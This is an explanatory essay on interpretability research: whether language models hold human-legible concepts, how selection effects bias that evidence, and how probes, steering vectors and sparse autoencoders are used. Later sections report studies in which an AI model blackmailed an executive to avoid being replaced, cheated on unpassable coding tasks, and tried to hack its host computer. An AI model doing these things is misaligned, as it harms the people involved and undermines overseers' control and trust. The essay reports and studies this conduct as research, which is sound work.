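# Human-legible representations in language models and the selection effects on the evidence for them

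## What it means to find a human concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's billions of numbers until its predictions are good. The developers do not choose these numbers and mostly do not know what any one of them does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Some of its best-known findings are parts of models that respond to familiar things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, mistakes in computer code, and sadness. These findings are relevant to an old worry that AI systems that write like people may work in ways quite foreign to people.

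In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that interpretability often uncovers "notably human-legible representations at work in current AI systems". He added that there are "serious selection effects" in the evidence, and that finding these representations is less surprising where they match "joints in nature", divisions useful to anything that has to understand the world. In a talk the following month, he again said that "obviously there's a lot of selection there". How much this selection weakens the evidence depends on how researchers find, label and choose the representations they publish.

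Carlsmith was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his reconstruction, their argument starts from the premise that current techniques will produce AIs motivated by a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn reward in training. Such an AI would most want a world that humans find basically valueless. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and optimise hard for what it wants, so building one would lead to that world.

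Carlsmith doubts the first premise. Training begins with a vast amount of human writing, so a model has to learn early what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". Natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to AI training, could not have aimed human motives directly at reproductive fitness, because no human had that concept until recently. An AI, by contrast, may well have the concept of honesty while training is still shaping its behaviour. Carlsmith also cites the interpretability findings and the fairly good behaviour of current models on unfamiliar inputs as evidence.

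An AI can have a concept without being motivated by it. Carlsmith quotes a slogan from the alignment literature, "the genie knows but doesn't care", and claims only that having human concepts early makes an AI more likely to end up with motives structured by them. He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are alien, and most of his essay argues that alien motives need not be catastrophic. He counts a motivation as "human-like" if it uses a human concept, even if the goal itself is not human, so an AI bent on maximising paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would qualify.

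### Activations, neurons and directions

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or fragment of a word. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes in the outputs of other units and puts out one number. The activation of a layer of neurons therefore has one entry per neuron.

A direction is a fixed list of numbers with as many entries as an activation, and the simplest way to get one is to average activations. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a toy network with three neurons, whose activations on texts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". How far a new activation x extends along a direction v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by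 the length of v, which is about 0.87 here. An activation of (1, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.94/0.87, or about 1.08. An activation of (0, 1, 0) scores zero, and would do so however strongly the second neuron fired. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions, and that the extent along a direction represents how strongly the feature is present. The classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) treats linearity as a useful simplification that holds in many cases but not all. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For instance,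 two neurons can hold three features if the directions point 120 degrees apart: (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, it scores 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative scores reads it correctly. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were present. The method therefore works only if few features are present at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for text because most topics are absent from most sentences.

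Overlap makes it harder to study neurons one by one. In the example, the first neuron outputs 0.5 for either feature, even if the two features are unrelated. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that polysemantic neurons occur in brains as well as in artificial networks, and count them among the reasons why a network can't be neatly decomposed into its neurons (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by 29 researchers). Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

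That history is now in dispute. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and car fronts was long a standard example of arbitrary mixing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, since it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are, which is a reason to go back to studying them. The dispute over the cat-and-car neuron shows that inputs can seem "unrelated" until an observer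 thinks of a description that covers them. It is hard to tell by looking at more pictures whether that description captures what the neuron detects or has been stretched to fit the examples.

### A test in two parts

A firmer standard needs to involve what the neuron or direction does. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes one. A part U of a model represents a concept C if:

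- U is active when the model receives instances of C (coactivation), and
- removing or manipulating U takes away or changes what C does in the model's predictions (functional role).

Freiesleben uses addition as an example. A part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This is a weak requirement, so a network can represent a human concept without working as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, where a person might simply carry. The strategy is hardly human-like, and researchers understood it only in retrospect, but it is legible because mathematicians have terms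 for it.

Much published evidence covers only the first half of the test, and Freiesleben shows how weak such evidence can be. Network dissection, a 2017 method for image classifiers, compares the region of a picture where a unit is most active with the region that people have marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if it scored at least 0.04, and even the best examples reached only about 0.3. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the affected class of images fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the claim that single units represent the concepts, though it leaves open whether many units together do.

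Ronge and colleagues test for both coactivation and functional role in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They study one latent, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, whose automatically generated description is "mentions of coffee and related terms". To test coactivation, they gave the model a paragraph about a café. The latent was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on their German and Japanese translations, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". On sentences the team had graded by closeness to coffee, from quantum physics up to a creamy cappuccino, its activity rose with each grade. To test functional role, they asked the model to continue "My favorite drink is". It wrote about margaritas and mojitos until they turned the latent up, when it wrote about coffee instead. They also used a prompt about a Swedish breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil,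 which the model had continued with Arabica coffee. With the latent turned down, it wrote about an unnamed "100% natural" health product. By Freiesleben's standard, this is a fair case of a model representing coffee, with some gaps.

A second latent, from a later layer of the same model, is described as "references to coffee". It too is active on coffee, but it is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The latent therefore passes both halves of the test for the letters "coff", but not for the drink. The two concepts would be hard to tell apart on ordinary text because coffee comes up far more often than coffins.

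Carlsmith has a thought experiment with the same structure, in which one AI is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty". Schmonesty leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in certain other cases. He argues that schmonesty may still be safe if it agrees with honesty wherever it matters. The example is less reassuring for someone interpreting a model's representations, because they would very likely label a direction for schmonesty "honesty".

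### The fishing net

Ronge and colleagues searched for the first coffee latent because they wanted a counterpart to the famous Golden Gate Bridge latent that researchers at Anthropic had published in 2024. They looked for one with a clear-cut meaning and a "normal" activation pattern. That is a sensible way to choose a demonstration, but the clarity of an example chosen this way doesn't indicate how clear the other latents in the dictionary are.

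In *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, Bostrom (2013) defines a selection effect as one that arises when our instruments sample only part of what we want to study, or sample some parts more densely than others. Even a very large sample can have this problem. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* ran a very large survey and predicted a big Republican win in the American presidential election, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

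A well-known illustration of a selection effect comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington and is reproduced by the mathematics archive MacTutor. An ichthyologist casts a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds many smaller creatures, which slip through the mesh. The ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

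The objection undermines only the first law, the one about length. The net selects creatures by length, so the catch is still decent evidence about gills unless length is correlated with having gills. Every science has selection effects, so what matters for interpretability is whether a given step selects for legibility. The ichthyologist's reply, that whatever the net can't catch isn't a fish, also has a counterpart in interpretability. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a LessWrong post, quotes a statement of the linear representation hypothesis from Anthropic's 2024 work that describes features as "meaningful concepts". If "meaningful" means "meaningful to us", then every feature is legible by definition, and anything else the network represents isn't counted.

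Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* connects selection effects to the requirement of total evidence, the principle that one should reason from everything one knows, including how the evidence was obtained. For example, suppose that either 90% or 10% of a model's features are legible, and that someone presents ten features, all legible. If the ten are a random sample, the chance of this result is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, if 90% of features are legible, and 0.1 to the tenth power, one in ten billion, if 10% are. The evidence then favours the 90% hypothesis by about 3.5 billion to one. If the person instead kept looking until they had found ten legible features, the result was practically certain under either hypothesis and favours neither. Actual research falls somewhere between these extremes. A team that also reports how many features it examined to find its ten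 gives readers most of what they need to correct for the search.

### Some, most, and the ones that matter

Claims about "human-legible representations" vary widely in strength. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are legible. Selection does little to undermine this claim, because two or three cases that pass both halves of Freiesleben's test would be enough to establish it, provided that the search was not so wide that a few latents would pass by luck.

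To show that most representations are legible, researchers would need to decide what to count and then examine a random sample. Ronge and colleagues used dictionaries with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, roughly a million in all. They examined a handful and did not claim these were representative. Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2024 had about 34 million entries for a single layer of its model, and its makers thought it was orders of magnitude short of complete. There are also reasons to expect many representations that people would not recognise. Image classifiers use fine textures that reliably predict the right answer but that people do not use, and Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. He gives no count, and his point may not apply as well to networks that learn from human writing.

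The third claim is that the representations that matter for behaviour, especially potentially harmful behaviour, are legible. This does not follow from the second claim. Even if 95% of a model's parts were legible, the other 5% could determine what it does in the cases people worry about. Legible parts could also combine into something illegible. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The third claim could also be true without the second, because a small number of legible representations might determine most of the behaviour that matters.

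Carlsmith needs only the first of these claims to argue that human concepts are available for training to build motives from, so long as the "some" includes honesty and helpfulness. He would need something close to the third to argue that the motives of current AIs are not alien, and would need to know what each representation does as well as what it is about. *The Story So Far* describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Researchers found that latents with labels such as "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active in those episodes. Blocking these latents made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped restrain it, although a natural guess from their labels would be that they were driving the behaviour.

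## What probes find when researchers choose the concept in advance

The most direct way to look for a concept in a language model is to pick the concept first and then test whether the model's activations encode it. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations while the model stays fixed. Much of the evidence that language models represent grammar, board positions, geography, truth and emotions comes from probes.

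### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the toy three-neuron network of the previous section represents cats. They collect texts, label each one 1 if it is about cats and 0 if it is not, run the texts through the network, and record the activation x that each produces at a chosen layer. A linear probe then estimates the probability that a text is about cats as

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

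Here w is a list of weights with one entry per neuron, w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, usually by minimising the sum of −log p over the cat texts and −log(1 − p) over the rest. With w = (4, 0, 2) and b = −2, the activation (1, 0.5, 0.4) gives z = 2.8 and a probability of about 0.94, while (0, 1, 0) gives z = −2 and a probability of about 0.12. For a quantity such as latitude, the researcher drops σ and fits w · x + b directly to the number. In both cases w is a direction in the space of activations, and the fitted probe is a guess that the network represents the concept along that direction.

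The last step is to test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. This matters because real activations have many entries. If they have 4,096, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, even one chosen by coin flips. A probe fitted to coin flips would do no better than chance on new examples.

### Grammar as distance

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by John Hewitt, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is only one link away, since it is the chef who was out of food.

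Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Their probe is a matrix B that transforms the activation h of each word. They adjusted B until the squared distance between two transformed words,

(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)),

came as close as possible to the number of links between the words in trees that people had drawn for newspaper sentences. On new sentences, they joined the words into the tree with the shortest total distance and compared it with the linguists' tree. The larger version of BERT got 82.5% of the links right. Linking every word to its neighbour gets 48.9%, and the same probe on a network with a randomly initialised layer got 59.8%. The transformed space needed at most 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in the model.

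The 23-point gap over the random network is good evidence that BERT learned something close to the grammar linguists describe. The missing 17.5% is harder to interpret, because the score counts every departure from the human tree as an error, whether BERT has a muddled version of human grammar or a consistent grammar of its own. Hewitt and Manning were aware of this problem and said they probed distances partly because this leaves a network some room to differ on arbitrary conventions, such as which word heads a prepositional phrase. In his post, Hewitt concedes that a probe can't show whether a model has learned a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract.

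### One board, two sets of labels

A series of studies on the board game Othello shows most clearly how much depends on the researcher's choice of labels. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and discs change colour when the opponent traps them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The most successful version was trained on 20 million games of random legal play. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that open on square C5 still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

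The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra hidden layer, which can combine entries of the activation in nonlinear ways, got the error down to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The model seemed to represent the board, but not along simple directions.

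Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the current player's point of view. The accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

A linear probe can't recover a disc's colour from a direction that encodes whether the disc belongs to the current player. Suppose the model puts a square at +1 along that direction when it holds the current player's disc and at −1 when it holds the opponent's. Black plays on odd turns, so a black disc sits at +1 on odd turns and −1 on even ones, and a white disc does the opposite. Over a whole game, the two colours look the same along that direction. Adding an input for whether the turn is odd or even doesn't help, because the colour depends on the product of the two quantities, which a probe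 with a hidden layer can compute but a weighted sum can't.

Both labellings make sense to people, and the 2022 result was correct. But the nonlinear probe had converted the model's labelling into the researchers' labelling, and its score gave no sign of this. In general, the more computation a probe can do, the more the concept it finds is the researcher's rather than the model's. If the model had tracked the board in terms that no Othello player would think of, a second paper might never have found the simpler description.

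Later work supports the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language model on the game. In some cases, a method that learned without labelled pairs of moves and board positions matched the two with up to 99% accuracy, which makes the result less dependent on supplied labels. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. They suspect that it uses shortcuts once few squares are empty. Part of what the model does therefore still lacks a description, even though a human concept fits almost perfectly in this case.

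### Places, dates and truth

Researchers can compare an Othello model with a known board, and Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) made the same kind of comparison with real places and dates. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places and fitted linear regressions to latitude and longitude, then did the same for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes placed new names accurately enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole region instead of scattered places, the predictions got worse but remained better than chance. Holding out a region is a harder test because a probe that has seen many French towns can place another fairly well just by recognising that the name is French.

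Truth is harder to isolate than location because many other properties correlate with it in any one set of sentences. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, used short, uncontroversial statements about topics such as which country a city is in. In sufficiently large models, true and false statements separated along a direction, and a probe fitted to one topic often worked on another. Moving activations along that direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true. But a direction fitted only to plain statements could fail on statements containing "not". In a set of plain statements about cities, the true ones also pair a city with a country it often appears next to. Negation breaks that link, so it helps to fit the probe to both statements and their negations.

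Probes fail more badly when the new data differ more from the data they were trained on. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to detect hallucinations (fabricated or false content) from the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms. A logistic probe on the best single layer scored 0.927 on answers to questions, but the same probe scored 0.244 on a more general set of texts. The model itself scored 0.542 when prompted to judge those texts. The probe's accuracy on them was as high as 71% only because most of them contained no hallucination.

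In the same study, detectors that combined directions from many layers avoided this failure, keeping an F1 of about 0.72 on the general texts. Some of the information about hallucination in the model's activations therefore carries over. The simple probe had fitted something narrower, though anyone who saw only its first score would have called it a hallucination direction.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

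A probe can also succeed because it learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

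| Activations from | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is slightly more accurate than the others, but it does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy and more than triples selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

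More worryingly, a linear probe on the untrained network's activations comes within 0.3 points of the tagging accuracy it reaches on ELMo's second layer. Most words usually have one part of speech, and even random weights preserve information about which word came in, so the probe can reach most of that accuracy from word identity alone. Only the selectivity scores show that the trained layer offers something other than word identity. Word identity is harder to read from that layer, yet tagging accuracy is nearly the same, which suggests that the probe is using information about grammar that ELMo learned.

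*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor stand-in for language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solver only has to memorise each word's tag. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore compares rather different kinds of task. This makes it hard to interpret a selectivity of 26 on its own, but it affects comparisons between probes much less.

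Researchers have since adapted the idea to other kinds of probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

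A highly selective probe may still detect something that merely correlates with the target property in the researcher's examples, because the random tags used to measure selectivity test only for memorisation. Such a correlation is the most likely explanation for the hallucination probe's collapse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

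### From reading to changing

Even a selective probe that transfers well shows only that the information is present. Activations carry a lot of information forward from the input, and later layers may ignore much of it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could still read the board in a single-layer Othello model, but the model didn't use that representation to choose its next move.

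The standard reply is to change the activation and see how the model's predictions change. Nanda and colleagues took the direction v that their probe had found for a square and replaced the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way should make the model predict moves that are legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions differed from those legal moves by an average of 2.72 errors before the change and 0.10 after it. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, guided by the nonlinear probe, had reduced the average to 0.12. This is strong evidence that the eight-layer model uses the board, and by Freiesleben's two-part test it represents the squares in terms of "mine" and "yours".

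In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same logic to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties. The result for each emotion is an "emotion vector", a direction computed by averaging rather than by fitting weights.

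The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test message, a user who has taken Tylenol feels "really great" and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, and changing nothing else, increased activity along the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team placed the model in a fictional company, where it reads emails showing that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without a push along any vector, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. A small push towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, while a push away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks that could not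 be passed honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with a strong push away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with a strong push towards it. In one of these tasks, the model pushed towards "desperate" cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

These are among the best reasons to think that human-legible representations can matter for harmful behaviour. But the labels are an imperfect guide to the effects. Pushes towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, while a push away from "nervous" increased it. A strong push towards "angry" made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues expect such behaviour to involve many interacting representations, "some human-like and some not".

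They also report a probe that didn't work out. They wanted to find a representation of a character's mood that would persist even while the character hid it, so they trained a classifier for 15 emotions on a varied set of dialogues. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have overfit to quirks of their dialogues. The held-out test alone would not have revealed that the probe's label was misleading.

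### Counting from the human side

These checks test whether a model represents a given concept, but they don't affect which concepts researchers look for. Researchers can only fit a probe for a concept they can label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that probing relies on a fixed set of concepts and may miss novel representations a model has learned.

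For this reason, the number of concepts in a probing study is easy to misread. Anthropic's averaging procedure produced 171 emotion vectors because it returns one for every word on the list, and it would also return one for each of 171 arbitrary piles of stories. The discoveries are in what the vectors are later found to do. The arrangement of the vectors is easy to misread too. Their main line of variation matches people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.81, for the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings), and the second matches how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues call this unsurprising, since simple numerical representations of the words might show the same pattern. The match is reassuring about the 171 words, but the method could not have found a state that plays an important role in the model and has no English name, because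 the list contained only English words.

A larger list of concepts has the same limit. In February 2026 Beaglehole and three colleagues published a study in *Science* that extracted vectors for 512 concepts. In the 2025 version, their method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It fits a nonlinear predictor at each layer, finds the direction along which the predictor's output changes most, and adds that direction to the model's activations to push its answers towards the concept. The method steered models towards some concepts that earlier methods had failed on, including particular human languages and writing styles. As with the Othello labels, one method's failure to find a concept is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the four researchers, told MIT News that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively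 exposed".

If that is right, we learn a good deal about how many human concepts are in the model, but not how much of the model they make up. Suppose that all 512 vectors correspond to features the model really uses. If the model has 1,000 features, at least half of them are human-legible. If it has a million, the 512 make up about 0.05%, and the study would have had the same result. Testing another 5,000 concepts from a dictionary would raise the minimum number of human-legible features, but we still wouldn't know what the remaining features are like.

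The evidence supports the weaker claim that some representations are legible, since the representation of the Othello board passes the tests and the one for "desperate" does fairly well. Carlsmith's argument depends on evidence about honesty, for which the work on truth is only a partial substitute, because a model can represent whether a statement is true without representing whether it is being honest. To estimate what share of a model's features people can recognise, researchers have to draw the list of candidates from the activations.

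## What sparse autoencoders are and what they have found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces such a list without anyone naming a concept first. Researchers choose a model, a layer, a body of text and the size of the dictionary, and an automatic procedure learns the directions. People then look at each latent and try to work out what it responds to. This seemed to remove the main limitation of probes, because a latent can correspond to something no researcher would have thought to look for. Latents that nobody can describe stay in the dictionary, so researchers can at least ask what share of its entries are legible.

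The developers of sparse autoencoders hoped that most features would be legible to people. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) notes that only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant in any given context, whereas a language model's raw activations have many active entries on every input. Rewriting the activations so that only a few entries are active at a time might therefore make them correspond to concepts, even though the training doesn't directly reward legibility. This argument is incomplete, because a feature can be active only rarely and still mean nothing to a person.

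### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list z with one entry per latent:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the entries of z are the weights. Because there are usually many more latents than entries in x, many different combinations would rebuild x equally well. Training chooses between them by minimising a loss:

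loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Either the directions in D must have a fixed length or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the directions.

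Suppose an SAE for the earlier example of three features in two neurons has three latents, with the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) in both E and D, and that b and c are zero. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, as before. The two negative readings are interference. If the decoder used them, it would return (0.75, 1.30), which is 1.5 times the correct length. ReLU sets them to zero, so z is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns the original input, (0.5, 0.87).

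The same example shows why training would favour these directions over the neurons. With λ at 0.1, the solution above has a penalty of 0.1. Two latents aligned with the two neurons could also rebuild the activation perfectly, but they would need the values 0.5 and 0.87, giving a penalty of 0.137. The procedure can therefore find the feature directions without any information about what the features are.

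It works less well when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the activation is (1, 0), the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0), half the original activation. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be much closer to perpendicular than in this example and interfere less.

The penalty also has a side effect. In the example, the loss is lowest when z₁ is 0.95, not 1, because trimming the value a little saves more in penalty than it costs in error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and imposing a hard limit on the number of active latents:

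z = TopK(E(x − b)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. In the example, it returns (1, 0, 0) when k = 1. The drawback is that every fragment of text gets the same number of latents, however much the model is representing there.

A low loss doesn't show that the latents are features of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a direction for each one, but would reveal no structure. They also checked whether their dictionaries contained latents for 61 properties that they expected a good one to have, such as the sentiment of a text. They acknowledge that this check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, so researchers' judgments of a dictionary's quality still depend on human expectations.

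### A model with 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. They chose latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data in ordinary characters) for close testing, because a simple program can check whether text belongs to one of these categories.

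Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text fragments on which the Arabic latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The latent misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", but another latent specific to Arabic script is active there. Removing the main latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Arabic script therefore passes both halves of Freiesleben's test, coactivation and functional role, although the model represents it with several latents.

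The evidence about functional role is especially useful because SAE training never uses the model's output. Bricken and colleagues worried that an SAE might pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use, and the effect on predictions is evidence against this for the latents they tested. The Arabic latent also didn't simply duplicate a single neuron, since the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second copy of the model, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, had an Arabic latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

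These are human concepts, but shallow ones. A model can recognise Arabic script from the characters alone, without representing what the text means.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling to the public. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given fragment of text. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million fragments, which leaves around 12 million working latents.

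Many of the latents they describe respond to concrete things, including individual people (Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher) and countries (Rwanda, Iceland). Several of the country latents respond to descriptions of the country as well as its name. Other latents respond to code syntax, or to an item's position in a list regardless of what the item is. Some are quite abstract, such as a latent for inner conflict, whose direction is similar to those of latents for balancing trade-offs, for opposing principles, and for reluctance and guilt. Another group responds to topics related to safety, such as deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons.

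Some latents are active on images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One is active on discussions of software backdoors and also on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This is good evidence of abstraction, since these inputs share no words and hardly any visual pattern. It is hard to describe what they have in common without mentioning concealment or covert access.

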